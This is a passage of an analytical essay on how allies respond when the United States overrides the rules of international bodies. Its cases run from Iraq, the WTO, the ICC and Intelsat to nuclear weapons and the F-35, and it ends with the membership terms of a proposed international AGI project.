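In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a last chance to disarm. The United States and Britain then sought a second resolution to authorise war. They abandoned the attempt on 17 March 2003, when it was clear the resolution would not pass, and invaded three days later. They did this openly, so secrecy played no part in how other states reacted.

No state left the UN over the war. States that objected withheld help instead. France and Germany sent no troops. Turkey's parliament voted on 1 March against letting American forces attack from Turkish soil, and the US army had to reroute a division to Kuwait. Spain, which had backed the invasion, withdrew its soldiers in 2004 after a change of government.

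Stone argues that force is cheaper and more effective for the United States when it works with an international organisation. Comparing the Iraq war with the Gulf War of 1991, which the Security Council did authorise, seems to support this. The Gulf War cost about $61 billion, and other countries paid about $54 billion of it. Congress had provided about $800 billion for the Iraq war by 2011, and allies paid very little towards the American costs.

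The missing resolution explains only part of the difference. The 1991 war was over in weeks, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had strong reasons to pay for it. The Iraq war was also unpopular in itself, and France and Germany opposed the invasion as well as the way it came about. The Security Council hadn't authorised NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 either, yet European allies flew many of the missions and afterwards supplied most of the peacekeepers. The breach of procedure was much the same as in Iraq, but most of the allies thought the Yugoslav war was justified. Their cooperation seems to have depended more on what they thought of the policy than on whether the Council had approved it.

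The Council soon accepted the result of the war. On 22 May 2003, two months after the invasion, it recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers and let them spend Iraq's oil revenue. Fourteen members voted in favour, including France, Germany, Russia and China, and Syria was absent. In October the Council unanimously authorised an American-led force. Governments that had refused to approve the war had reasons to accept its result, because Iraq needed some lawful administration and they would have had no say in it if they stayed out.

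### The WTO's appeal judges

Until 2019, a government that lost a case at the WTO could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven judges, three of whom heard each appeal. The WTO appoints these judges by consensus. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge, Seung Wha Chang, and since 2017 it has blocked every appointment. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges expired, leaving too few to hear appeals.

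This was a lawful veto, but its effect went much further than that of most overrides. Under WTO rules, a ruling can't take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing to a court with no judges. The United States did so itself within days, and Indonesia did so in December 2022 after losing a case over its ban on exporting nickel ore.

The blockage was public. About 130 members have repeatedly asked for new appointments to the WTO's appeals court, and the United States has refused each time. No member left the WTO in response. In April 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil, Canada and others agreed to send appeals in disputes between themselves to arbitrators instead. An existing article of the WTO's rules allowed this, and the United States could not veto it. Japan joined the arrangement in 2023 and Britain in 2025. The arbitrators issued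 their first award in December 2022, on Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate against governments that avoid a ruling by appealing to the empty court.

The substitute does little to punish the United States, because it applies only between governments that have joined. The United States can still leave a ruling against it unresolved by appealing. The block also hurts American exporters, who can't enforce a win against a government that appeals, but the United States can threaten tariffs of its own instead. Presidents of both parties have kept up the block, which suggests that they think it does the country little harm.

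The members that built the replacement court may not have been reacting to American behaviour as such. They wanted appeals, and would have needed a replacement whatever had caused the original court to collapse. The United States also had some grounds for complaint. Its officials said that the judges were making law that members had never agreed to, and Stone, writing years before the collapse, described an emerging "judicial activism" at the WTO. Some of the drift away from the organisation began even earlier. Stone dates it to the stalemate in trade negotiations after the Uruguay Round, when countries with good alternatives turned to bilateral and regional treaties.

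### The United States leaves

In the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026, the dominant state itself decided that membership wasn't worth having, whereas the usual question is whether weaker states will decide that. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), the memorandum that followed President Trump's 2025 review of American memberships, lists 66 bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it, and says the review is continuing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says the country is leaving because these bodies no longer serve American interests.

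The figure of 66 makes the withdrawal look larger than it was, because many entries on the UN list, such as UN Water or the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are parts of the UN and have no membership to give up. For these, the Federal Register text defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding, as far as the law permits. The 66 therefore can't be compared with the 18 earlier American withdrawals in the data on formal organisations. But some entries matter a great deal, above all the UN's climate convention and its scientific panel on climate change.

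The memorandum doesn't list the IMF, the World Bank or the WTO. The United States has a veto over major decisions at the Fund and the Bank, and it had already disabled the part of the WTO it disliked most. Stone's theory would predict these omissions, since a dominant state has more reason to stay in organisations where it can get its way. But ideology would explain the list about as well, because many of the bodies on it deal with climate, gender or migration.

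The World Health Organization (WHO) is the best case for seeing whether other states follow the United States out of an organisation, because it has a clear membership and the United States paid for so much of it, about 18 percent of its funding according to BusinessDay. Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, to take effect a year later. Argentina, whose president is an ally of Trump's, announced two weeks after the order that it would leave too, but there was no wider exodus. In May 2025 the remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 percent, but they still had to cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. China promised $500 million over five years.

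So WHO kept nearly all its members but lost some of its funding, and a rival gained standing there for a modest sum. The pattern elsewhere is similar. Israel announced in January 2026 that it would cut ties with several UN bodies, some of them on the American list. When the second American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement took effect that month, no other country had left.

The states that followed the United States out were friends of the Trump administration with complaints of their own, and they might have left anyway. Those that stayed may have done so because they value the organisations, or because leaving would have brought them nothing. We therefore can't learn much about anger at the United States from either group's choice. We need governments' own explanations for that, and one government's was unusually frank.

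### Why Canada went along, and why it stopped

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Canada's prime minister said that countries like his had always known the story of a rules-based order was partly false (Carney, 2026, *Davos 2026*). They knew that "the strongest would exempt themselves when convenient", that trade rules applied unevenly, and that international law applied more strictly to some countries than to others. He said they kept quiet because they benefited from American dominance, which helped to provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system, collective security and ways of settling disputes.

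Carney is describing something close to Stone's bargain, from a member's position. His account also bears on whether a dominant state loses most from overrides when they are visible, frequent or harmful. Canada had seen the exceptions for decades without defecting. In Carney's account, the change came when great powers began to use economic ties as weapons, through tariffs, payment systems and supply chains, so that the ties that had rewarded members for going along became a danger to them.

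In the worked example, the weak member accepts an override one year in five when an ordinary year is worth 10 to it, but only one year in thirteen when an ordinary year is worth 6. A dominant state that makes ordinary membership worse therefore has to override the rules much less often to keep its partners, and there is no sign that the United States was planning to override them less often.

Carney also explained why the silence had lasted so long, using a story from the Czech dissident Václav Havel. A greengrocer under communism puts a party slogan in his window every morning. Neither he nor his neighbours believe it, but they all display one to avoid trouble, and so the system survives. An exception that every government knows about may do little harm until one of them talks about it openly, because until then none can be sure who would stand with it. Carney added that countries negotiating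 alone with a hegemon compete to be the most accommodating.

Canada's next steps were more cautious than the speech. It left no organisation, and Carney called its commitment to NATO's mutual defence clause unwavering. It hedged by signing 12 trade and security agreements on four continents in six months and joining the EU's defence procurement scheme, and it plans to double its defence spending by the end of the decade. It is also working with other democracies on AI so that it doesn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies.

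When politicians explain a change of policy, they are also defending it. Berry and Shelton (2026), in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*, report that Carney gave the speech during American threats to Greenland. Trump had also spent much of the previous year talking of making Canada the 51st state. A country threatened by its neighbour will look for other allies whether or not the WTO's rules have weakened. Carney's general complaint about rules may be sincere, but the threats may have had more to do with the change of policy.

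### The prosecutor's email

The United States can also pressure an organisation it never joined, through the companies that the organisation depends on. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes and crimes against humanity. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan.

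Court staff said Microsoft then cancelled Khan's email address and he had to move to a Swiss provider, as Quell (2025) reported in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*. Khan's British bank accounts were blocked too. Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the official, and had never suspended its services to the court itself. This leaves open who switched the account off. Neither Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, nor the court would discuss the details, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft's lawyers have reportedly since concluded that the company only supplies a platform, so customers must decide which of their employees may use it.

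The dispute over who was responsible made little practical difference to the court, because its chief prosecutor had still lost a work tool as a result of a decision in Washington. In October 2025 the court chose to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Osvaldo Zavala Giler, a senior court official, accepted that this would be "expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term", according to Brussels Signal (2025). By September 2026 the court had stopped using Microsoft's software, paid its staff months in advance and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance (Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), citing the Financial Times).

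The court needed these preparations, because on 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned it as a whole. *'Piece by piece': Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026) reported that American companies have six months to end their dealings with the court, and that it will lose access to US dollars. According to *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (Xinhua, 2026), a temporary licence keeps the court running for 180 days, which the State Department said was to give its member states time to address American concerns. A separate licence covers IT services. The court's break with Microsoft may also be less complete than it sounded in September, since *Tutkijat* (Demokraatti, 2026) reported in November that the new sanctions were hampering the court's daily work, partly through Microsoft's services.

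Switching to a European supplier doesn't help if that supplier also fears the United States. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court before the October sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). The EU's blocking statute could forbid European companies to comply with the sanctions, but Quell reported that the Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option". Eight American allies, including Canada, Germany, Japan and Britain, jointly objected to the sanctions. Eight weeks later, on 4 December, the EU's justice commissioner still gave no clear answer on whether the EU would use the statute (Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*).

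Some of the move away from Microsoft would have happened without the story about Khan's email account. The German army signed a seven-year contract for openDesk in April 2025, a month before that story broke, according to Brussels Signal. Open-source software also appeals to governments that want to control their own data. But the court's reasons are clearer than most, because Zavala Giler tied the decision to the court's circumstances and accepted that the new software would be worse for a while.

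Microsoft has its own reason to resist, which resembles a participation constraint. In the British parliament's Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the MP Charlie Maynard argued that the US government has more leverage over Microsoft than anyone else does. The company's Hugh Milward answered that it wouldn't have a business for long if it willingly cut off its customers. His answer doesn't cover cutoffs that Microsoft is forced to make. The risk of losing customers gives it a reason to lobby against sanctions and to fight them in court, as it has promised to do for governments, but if those efforts fail it has to obey.

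### What members did, and how soon

| Episode | Who left | What the others did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF loans, 1997 | None of the borrowers | Built reserves and a regional fund | About two and a half years for the fund, about ten for large reserves |
| Iraq, 2003 | Nobody left the UN | Withheld troops and money, then authorised the occupation | Two months until the Council cooperated |
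| WTO appeals, from 2016 | Nobody | Built a substitute | Four years from the first block, under five months from the court's collapse |
| US withdrawals, 2025–26 | Argentina from WHO, Israel from several UN bodies | Stayed, and at WHO paid more | Four months until WHO's members raised their dues |
| ICC sanctions, from 2025 | Not applicable, as the US never joined | The court changed its software, and allies protested | Eight months to decide, about nineteen to switch |

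No member in these cases left an organisation to punish the United States for breaking its rules. The few members that did leave were on the American side. Far more often, members hedged or built substitutes while remaining in the organisation. We can't estimate a rate from these cases, which are famous partly because somebody reacted. Including overrides that drew no response would make members look even more compliant.

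The delays also make the override cost, K, smaller than it first appears. The formula for K treats the loss of cooperation as immediate. In the worked example, an expected loss of 30 and a direct cost of 2 give a K of 32. If the loss comes three years later and the dominant state discounts the future at 5 percent a year, the loss counts for about 26, K falls to 28, and overrides happen in 30 percent of years instead of 20 percent. If the loss comes ten years later, as with the Asian reserves, K is about 20 and the dominant state overrides the rules in almost half of years. A president who expects to be out of office by then may not count the loss at all.

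How soon a substitute is ready depends heavily on when work on it starts. The WTO's replacement for its appeals court was ready within five months of the court's collapse because the EU and Canada had agreed on a version between themselves in July 2019, while the court was still working. The ICC chose its new software only after its prosecutor had lost his account, and it was still finding gaps when the larger sanctions came.

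## What happened in technology programmes led by one state?

Governments that share a technology programme with a stronger partner usually join because they can't yet build the technology themselves. The stronger partner often controls something essential to the programme, such as rockets or software. The United States has led such programmes for satellites, nuclear weapons and fighter aircraft, and in each one at least one partner lost access to something or feared it would.

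### Why allies joined Intelsat

Intelsat, the model for Forethought's AGI plan, owned and ran the first global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States could have built the system alone. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any other government had signed an agreement.

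The United States wanted partners for a communications satellite system. It was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and a system built with other countries would be better propaganda against the Soviet Union than one it imposed on them. It also needed some cooperation, because radio frequencies were allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote, and other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

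European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that their technology wasn't good enough. They negotiated as a bloc to get the best terms they could. Members would get satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to the programme's inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. Their firms would get contracts in proportion to their countries' investment, but only if they could compete on price and quality.

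The United States insisted on bringing Canada, Japan and Australia into the talks as a counterweight to the Europeans. It kept developing countries out because it expected them to ask for one vote per country.

### Sixty percent of the votes

The founders signed interim agreements in August 1964. Votes depended on how much each member was expected to use the system, judged by its long-distance telephone traffic. American calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico counted too, and the United States began with 60.1 percent. New members could take no more than 17 percent of the votes between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. Forethought puts the lowest possible American share at 50.5 percent. (Some histories give the starting share as 61 percent, which fits this floor better, since 61 less 17 percent of itself is 50.6.)

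The United States could therefore block any decision, but it needed another 12.5 points from other members to pass fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed at least four from Europe. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days.

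At the start, a united Europe could delay a contract for two months but couldn't stop it alone. But if even one of the other three sided with Europe, the United States would fall short of 8.5. This made small members' votes valuable, but only when the Europeans were united against the United States.

In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. As at the IMF, the United States exerted much of its influence before the vote. COMSAT, an American company, managed the system for the members, so it both proposed projects and carried them out. By the early 1970s the United States was providing 52 percent of Intelsat's capital, while 92 percent of Intelsat's spending went to the United States.

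Intelsat's rules sent contracts to the most competitive firms, and American firms were well ahead, so their winning most of the early work wasn't an override. Their lead later shrank. The CIA's declassified memo *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) reported that firms outside the United States got none of the work on the first generation of Intelsat satellites, 3 percent on the second, 6 percent on the third and between 28 and 37 percent on the fourth.

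### The price of early control

The United States got these terms by promising to renegotiate them. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better deal later. The American negotiators tried to make the interim period before renegotiation as long as possible.

The United States gave up less by making the promise than it might seem, because the most important choice came early. The telephone company AT&T had planned a network of satellites in lower orbits, which would have needed expensive ground stations and served mainly rich countries. The US government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler stations, so that the system could reach developing countries. Once Intelsat had chosen geostationary satellites, control over later decisions mattered less to the United States.

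Suppose a state controls a project for the first nine of its 20 years and then gives up control. The table shows what share of the value of full 20-year control the state receives if it discounts the future at 5 percent a year.

| Yearly value of control | Share of the value that falls in the first nine years |
|---|---|
| Falls by 20 percent a year | 92% |
| Stays the same | 57% |
| Grows by 20 percent a year | 17% |

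The dominant state loses almost nothing by promising to renegotiate in the first case, but in the last case it gives up most of the value of control, so it will be less willing to make the promise and more tempted to break it. Forethought accepts that the United States might refuse such a deal on AGI if it expected its dominance to grow.

### What the members won

The conference to replace the interim agreements opened in Washington in February 1969. Intelsat had 67 members by then, but the Swiss delegate pointed out that about half the members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for the field, had been unable to join. *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969) contains this and other opening statements. Canada wanted the managers to be part of the organisation itself, which would mean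 replacing COMSAT.

The weaker members disagreed among themselves. France wanted groups of countries to be free to run regional satellite systems, and the United States opposed this. Malaysia sided with the United States. Its delegate argued that a few rich countries would take the most profitable traffic and leave poor countries to pay for the global system.

In May 1971, members agreed a new treaty based on a compromise from Japan and Australia. It took effect in February 1973. The treaty capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system, and required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) gave each state one vote in a new assembly, which needed a two-thirds majority for matters of substance. The assembly would review any member's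 plan for a separate satellite system but could only make recommendations.

The United States had promised to hold these talks, but not to accept any particular result. American officials had worried since the mid-1960s about what would happen if they kept too much control. A NASA paper of April 1966 warned that Intelsat's health depended partly on its main partners feeling that they weren't puppets of the United States. Another NASA official feared that a crisis in Europe's space programmes would end with Europe building a competing system. These officials wanted the United States to hold back because they expected its partners to build an alternative otherwise, and evidence of this kind is missing for the IMF.

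France and West Germany were already trying to build one, having agreed in June 1967 to develop two communications satellites called Symphonie. The CIA memo attributes Intelsat's acceptance of regional systems to growing pressure from Symphonie's backers, other West European countries and Japan. This fits Lipscy's theory that members win concessions when they can credibly turn to an alternative.

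But the members' alternative, Symphonie, was still over budget and behind schedule when they won. By the end of 1970, its budget had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, and its first launch had slipped from 1969 to 1973. The prospect of a rival was evidently enough, though it's hard to say how much it added to the promise of 1964, because both favoured the same outcome. Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, explains the outcome as an interplay of technology and politics.

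Intelsat faced real competition only later. Eutelsat, a European regional organisation, launched its first satellite in 1983. By 2000, only 19 of the more than 200 commercial geostationary satellites belonged to Intelsat, according to *Communication Breakdown* (Katkin, 2005). Congress passed a law in 2000 requiring Intelsat's privatisation, and private investors bought its satellites in 2005 for $5 billion.

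The buyer was subject to American law, and some developing countries feared that the US government could order it to cut off service to countries the government disliked. Katkin considered this unlikely, partly because existing US law protected service to every country. Still, the cap on American votes could not protect these countries once the votes no longer controlled the satellites.

### Did American launch terms produce Ariane?

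France and West Germany could build a satellite but needed another country to launch it, and the United States was the only Western country with a suitable rocket. In September 1965 President Johnson had approved a policy of refusing help that would significantly encourage other countries' communications satellite systems. He relaxed it slightly in 1967, when officials worried about pushing Europe to compete.

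In 1968, Symphonie's directors asked to buy two launches from NASA. NASA replied in October that it would provide them if both sides agreed that the satellites were experimental. The directors took this to mean that the United States wouldn't launch a commercial successor, so they planned to use Europa II, a rocket that several European countries were developing together.

The argument then moved to Intelsat's voting rules. In October 1970 a senior American official, Alexis Johnson, wrote that the United States would launch a European regional system unless Intelsat found against it. The Europeans took this to mean that only a two-thirds vote against them could stop a launch. In February 1971 Johnson wrote that they would need a two-thirds vote in favour. With 77 members voting, the Europeans would have needed 52 supporters instead of 26. COMSAT and the American aerospace industry had lobbied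 for the change.

The United States came closest to overriding Intelsat's rules when it refused to launch anything the assembly hadn't approved. Under the treaty, the assembly could only make recommendations, but this refusal gave them the force of a veto without any change to the treaty. The United States could do this because it controlled the rockets, which were not part of Intelsat or subject to its voting rules.

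The Europa II rocket failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union was willing to launch the Symphonie satellites but couldn't do so before 1976. France and West Germany accepted the American launch terms in June 1974, and the satellites were launched from Florida that December and in August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* reports that the contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses.

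By then Europe had decided to build a new rocket, Ariane. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, a history by ArianeGroup, the company that now makes Ariane rockets, says the American conditions on Symphonie prompted the programme. André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, thought Europe would never have approved Ariane if the United States had sold the two launches unconditionally.

The American terms for launching the Symphonie satellites probably mattered less to Europe's decision to build Ariane than is sometimes claimed. European governments began negotiating over a joint rocket in 1960, seven years before the Symphonie project existed, and France wanted an independent rocket throughout. Britain preferred to buy cheaper American launches, and West Germany lost its enthusiasm after Europa II failed. Both supported Ariane in July 1973 as part of a package that included the projects they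 preferred, a maritime satellite for Britain and a laboratory to fly on the American Space Shuttle for West Germany. If the American terms had been decisive for these two governments, the package wouldn't have been necessary.

More probably, the dispute gave France a strong argument when the decision was close. The Ariane rocket was also easier to approve because its designers avoided ambitious new technology.

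Ariane first flew in December 1979, 11 years after NASA's reply about Symphonie. Intelsat was an early customer. Its first order, in the late 1970s, made the proposal for a company to sell Ariane's launches more credible, the person who made the proposal recalled in Via Satellite (2026). By the mid-1990s Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch market. In the early 1970s, American officials had seen less need to discourage a European rocket because they expected the Space Shuttle to make it obsolete.

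Europe is independent in space only in what its Ariane rockets can do. It never developed a way to send its own astronauts into space, and the head of the European Space Agency complains that American decisions to pause or cancel joint missions have disrupted its exploration plans (Aschbacher, in *Are we pilots or passengers*).

### An agreement that Congress hadn't seen

British scientists were ahead in the early work on the atomic bomb. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, and that October President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort. The British responded coolly, partly because they thought they had more to give than to gain. Britain had missed its best chance to bargain by early 1943, when the American project was far larger and its leaders had sharply restricted what they told the British.

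Roosevelt and Winston Churchill restored cooperation with the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. The two countries agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give others information about it without each other's consent. Britain let the US president decide its share of any commercial benefits after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would oversee the work.

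Formally, this gave Britain a veto over the most important decision in the programme. In July 1945 the committee recorded British consent to the use of the bomb against Japan. Churchill's government never seriously considered refusing, so we don't know whether a refusal would have stopped the United States.

In September 1944 the two leaders also agreed that cooperation would continue after the war until both decided to end it. They kept both agreements secret. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and American officials couldn't find their copy of the second agreement for some time. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which prohibited giving other countries information about nuclear weapons. Few who voted for it knew that Roosevelt had promised to share such information with Britain.

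The formula for the override cost, K, assumes that the dominant state knows what cooperation it is putting at risk, but Congress didn't know. Secrecy had made it easier for Roosevelt to give Britain generous terms, but it also meant that hardly anyone in Congress could defend them. British ministers couldn't easily complain in public either, since the text of the Quebec Agreement stayed secret until Churchill revealed it in 1954.

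When leading senators learned about the British veto in 1947, they were appalled and wanted to end it. Britain gave it up in January 1948. The two countries had been sharing uranium from the Belgian Congo, and Britain also let the United States take all of it for the next two years. In return, Britain got a limited exchange of information that excluded weapon design. The uranium gave Britain some leverage, but not enough to get back what it had lost.

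A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952, about six years after the American act. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the main American weapons laboratory, led the effort, so the wartime partnership had given Britain much of what it needed to continue alone. Britain first successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957.

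In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to allow sharing weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed an agreement that July. Britain seems to have regained American cooperation by developing its own weapons. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also helped, because it made President Eisenhower keener to pool allied science.

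France is a counterexample. It tested a bomb in 1960 without American help, and the United States responded in 1964 with a policy against helping France with its nuclear missiles. The American government feared the spread of nuclear weapons and disliked France's independent strategy. A member that builds its own version of a technology may get better terms from the dominant state, or it may become a rival.

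### Turkey and the F-35

The F-35 is an American-designed fighter that the United States agreed to develop and produce with Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Denmark, Norway and Turkey. Partners paid part of the development costs, and their companies make parts for every country's aircraft.

Turkey planned to buy about 100 F-35 jets and had paid about $1.4 billion. But it also bought a Russian air defence system, the S-400, and the United States said operating the two together would help Russia learn how to detect the F-35. The first Russian equipment arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later the United States announced it was removing Turkey from the programme. It kept the jets it had built for Turkey and sent the Turkish pilots home from their training in Arizona.

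Turkish officials objected that the partners' memorandum had no procedure for expelling anyone. If they were right, expelling Turkey was an override in the strict sense, and a very public one. No other partner left. They knew the United States had warned Turkey repeatedly, and none of them wanted Russia to learn how to track their aircraft. The remaining eight partners later signed a new memorandum.

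Turkish firms had been making about 900 of the aircraft's parts. The Pentagon estimated that finding new suppliers would cost between $500 million and $600 million, a small sum in a programme that costs hundreds of billions. Replacing the Turkish firms took longer than expected, so the Pentagon kept buying from them for a while. But making essential parts gave Turkey little protection, because other firms could learn to make them.

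Turkey stayed in NATO and put more effort into its own fighter, Kaan, which it had started planning years before. Kaan first flew in February 2024, but its early versions use American engines, which need American export licences. In October 2025 Turkey also ordered 20 Typhoon fighters from Britain.

### What the other partners fear

Other partners began to worry about their own aircraft in March 2025, when the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. President Trump added to their worry later that month by saying that allies might get a weaker version of a newer American fighter because they might one day stop being allies.

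The most dramatic fear is that Washington could use a "kill switch" to disable an F-35 remotely. The F-35 programme office and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said there isn't one. Belgium's chief of defence also dismissed the idea, and nobody has published evidence for it. But partners can't fully check, because they don't control the aircraft's software.

The United States has well-documented ways to affect a partner's fleet without a kill switch. Spare parts come from a shared pool, and the US Defense Department owns each part until it goes into an aircraft. Laboratories at an air force base in Florida prepare most of the data files that help the jet recognise threats, though staff from several partner countries work there. The software needs regular American updates. Israel negotiated unusual freedom to install its own systems, which suggests that the other buyers' dependence isn't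 technically necessary.

If the United States withdrew all of this, a partner's jets would still fly at first, but they would become harder to repair and easier to shoot down. How quickly this would happen is disputed. The United States has a documented power to withhold support, but it has never cut off a partner that already had its jets at home, so the fear is about whether it would.

Partners have reacted differently. Canada ordered a review in March 2025 of its plan to buy 88 F-35s, although it had already committed money for the first 16. Saab offered to assemble the Swedish Gripen in Canada instead, but the Gripen also has an American engine. The head of the Danish parliament's defence committee said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35. But in October 2025, while Trump was still demanding Greenland, Denmark announced it would buy 16 more.

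Denmark's choice makes sense if the alternatives are worse. No European aircraft in service is as hard to detect by radar as the F-35, and a small air force that already has F-35s would have to pay for new training and maintenance to run a second type. Britain and Italy are developing a new fighter with Japan, but they began in 2022, before the current alarm, and don't expect it in service until 2035.

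### How long the substitutes took

| Case | What the partners could do instead | How visible the American action was | Time to a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, from 1964 | Very little at first, then plan regional systems | In the treaty, for everyone to see | Nearly nine years to better terms, 19 to Eutelsat's first satellite |
| Symphonie, from 1968 | Wait for a European or Soviet rocket | Known to the governments affected | 11 years to Ariane's first flight |
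| Nuclear weapons, from 1946 | Build a bomb with scientists who had worked on the first | Public law, secret promise | Six years to a British bomb, 12 to renewed cooperation |
| F-35, from 2019 | Buy older types of fighter or develop a new one | Public | Under five years to Kaan's first flight, longer to a fleet |

How public each action was explains little of the difference between these cases. Turkey's removal was the most public of the American actions, and no other partner left because of it. The broken promise to Britain was mostly secret, but Britain, the partner that had lost something, knew about it and responded by building its own bomb. Whether other countries knew made little difference, because they couldn't have done much to help.

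The partners' ability to build a substitute mattered more. Britain finished one fastest because its scientists had done much of the work inside the American project. The Europeans took longer to build rockets because the United States had been careful about what it shared. A partner that only pays, or only supplies parts, learns less than one whose engineers help design the whole system.

Many of the substitutes also needed something from the United States. Symphonie flew on an American rocket, and Kaan uses American engines. This dependence gave Washington a second chance to set conditions after the partner had spent its money.

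Intelsat's members gained the most for their effort, because they got a much larger say before any rival satellite was in orbit. Their written agreement set a date for renegotiation, and both sides expected the members to be stronger by then. Britain had a promise with no date, and it was much weaker after the war than when it first turned down a joint project.

Even these times are probably too optimistic, because they come only from governments that continued until they succeeded. Canada had a seat on the wartime committee and a nuclear laboratory in Montreal but never built a bomb.

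## What would members gain from an AGI project, and could they afford to leave?

By early December 2026, no government appeared to have proposed building AGI jointly with the United States. The nearest thing to a multinational project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will pool government computing capacity and private investment in a new non-profit laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will work on frontier (the most capable) models and should open in the second quarter of 2027 with initial funding of over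 €1 billion.

Other governments have asked to supervise AI rather than build it. In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and suggested a new international body to set standards and check compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Australia signed the call, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not.

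The United States has organised its partners around the AI supply chain instead. In December 2025 it announced Pax Silica, a declaration on the raw materials, energy, chips and software that AI needs. According to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*, early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, but not the Netherlands.

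### What members and outsiders would get

Forethought's plan is much more specific than anything governments have announced, though Forethought presents it as work in progress. The project's nine founders would be the United States and eight allies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part. China, the European Union and Taiwan could all join later as ordinary members. The draft treaty sorts countries into members, non-members "in good standing" and everyone else.

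| Status | What the country gets | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Profits in line with its investment, a say in decisions, the right to buy frontier chips, and everything in the next row | Contribute money, goods or services, and train no very large model without the project's approval |
| Non-member in good standing | A small share of the profits, paid access to the models the project releases, trade in AI products, and a promise that the project won't use AI to violate its sovereignty | Train no very large model without permission, and commit no cyberattack or other aggression against members |
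| Not in good standing | None of this, and no AI-related trade | |

A model counts as very large if training it takes more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, although the project could change this limit. Frontier chips include anything as good as Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, so even an outsider that follows the rules would have trouble running much AI of its own.

Members' and outsiders' profits would also differ greatly. The eight allies would together hold 15 percent of the shares, an average of about 1.9 percent each. Countries in good standing would share 10 percent, half divided equally and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, Canada would get roughly 0.05 percent. But members have to invest to get their shares and outsiders apparently don't, so the gap in net gains is smaller than the gap in profits.

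A member that left without building a rival project would lose its vote, its access to chips and most of its profits, but it could still buy AI. If it left to build a rival, the other members would stop all AI-related trade with it. AGI could do nearly all economically useful work, so it is unclear what trade would fall outside that ban. Intelsat's members won better terms partly because France and West Germany were building a rival satellite, but the draft AGI treaty reserves its heaviest penalty for building a rival.

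### What exclusion does to the bargain

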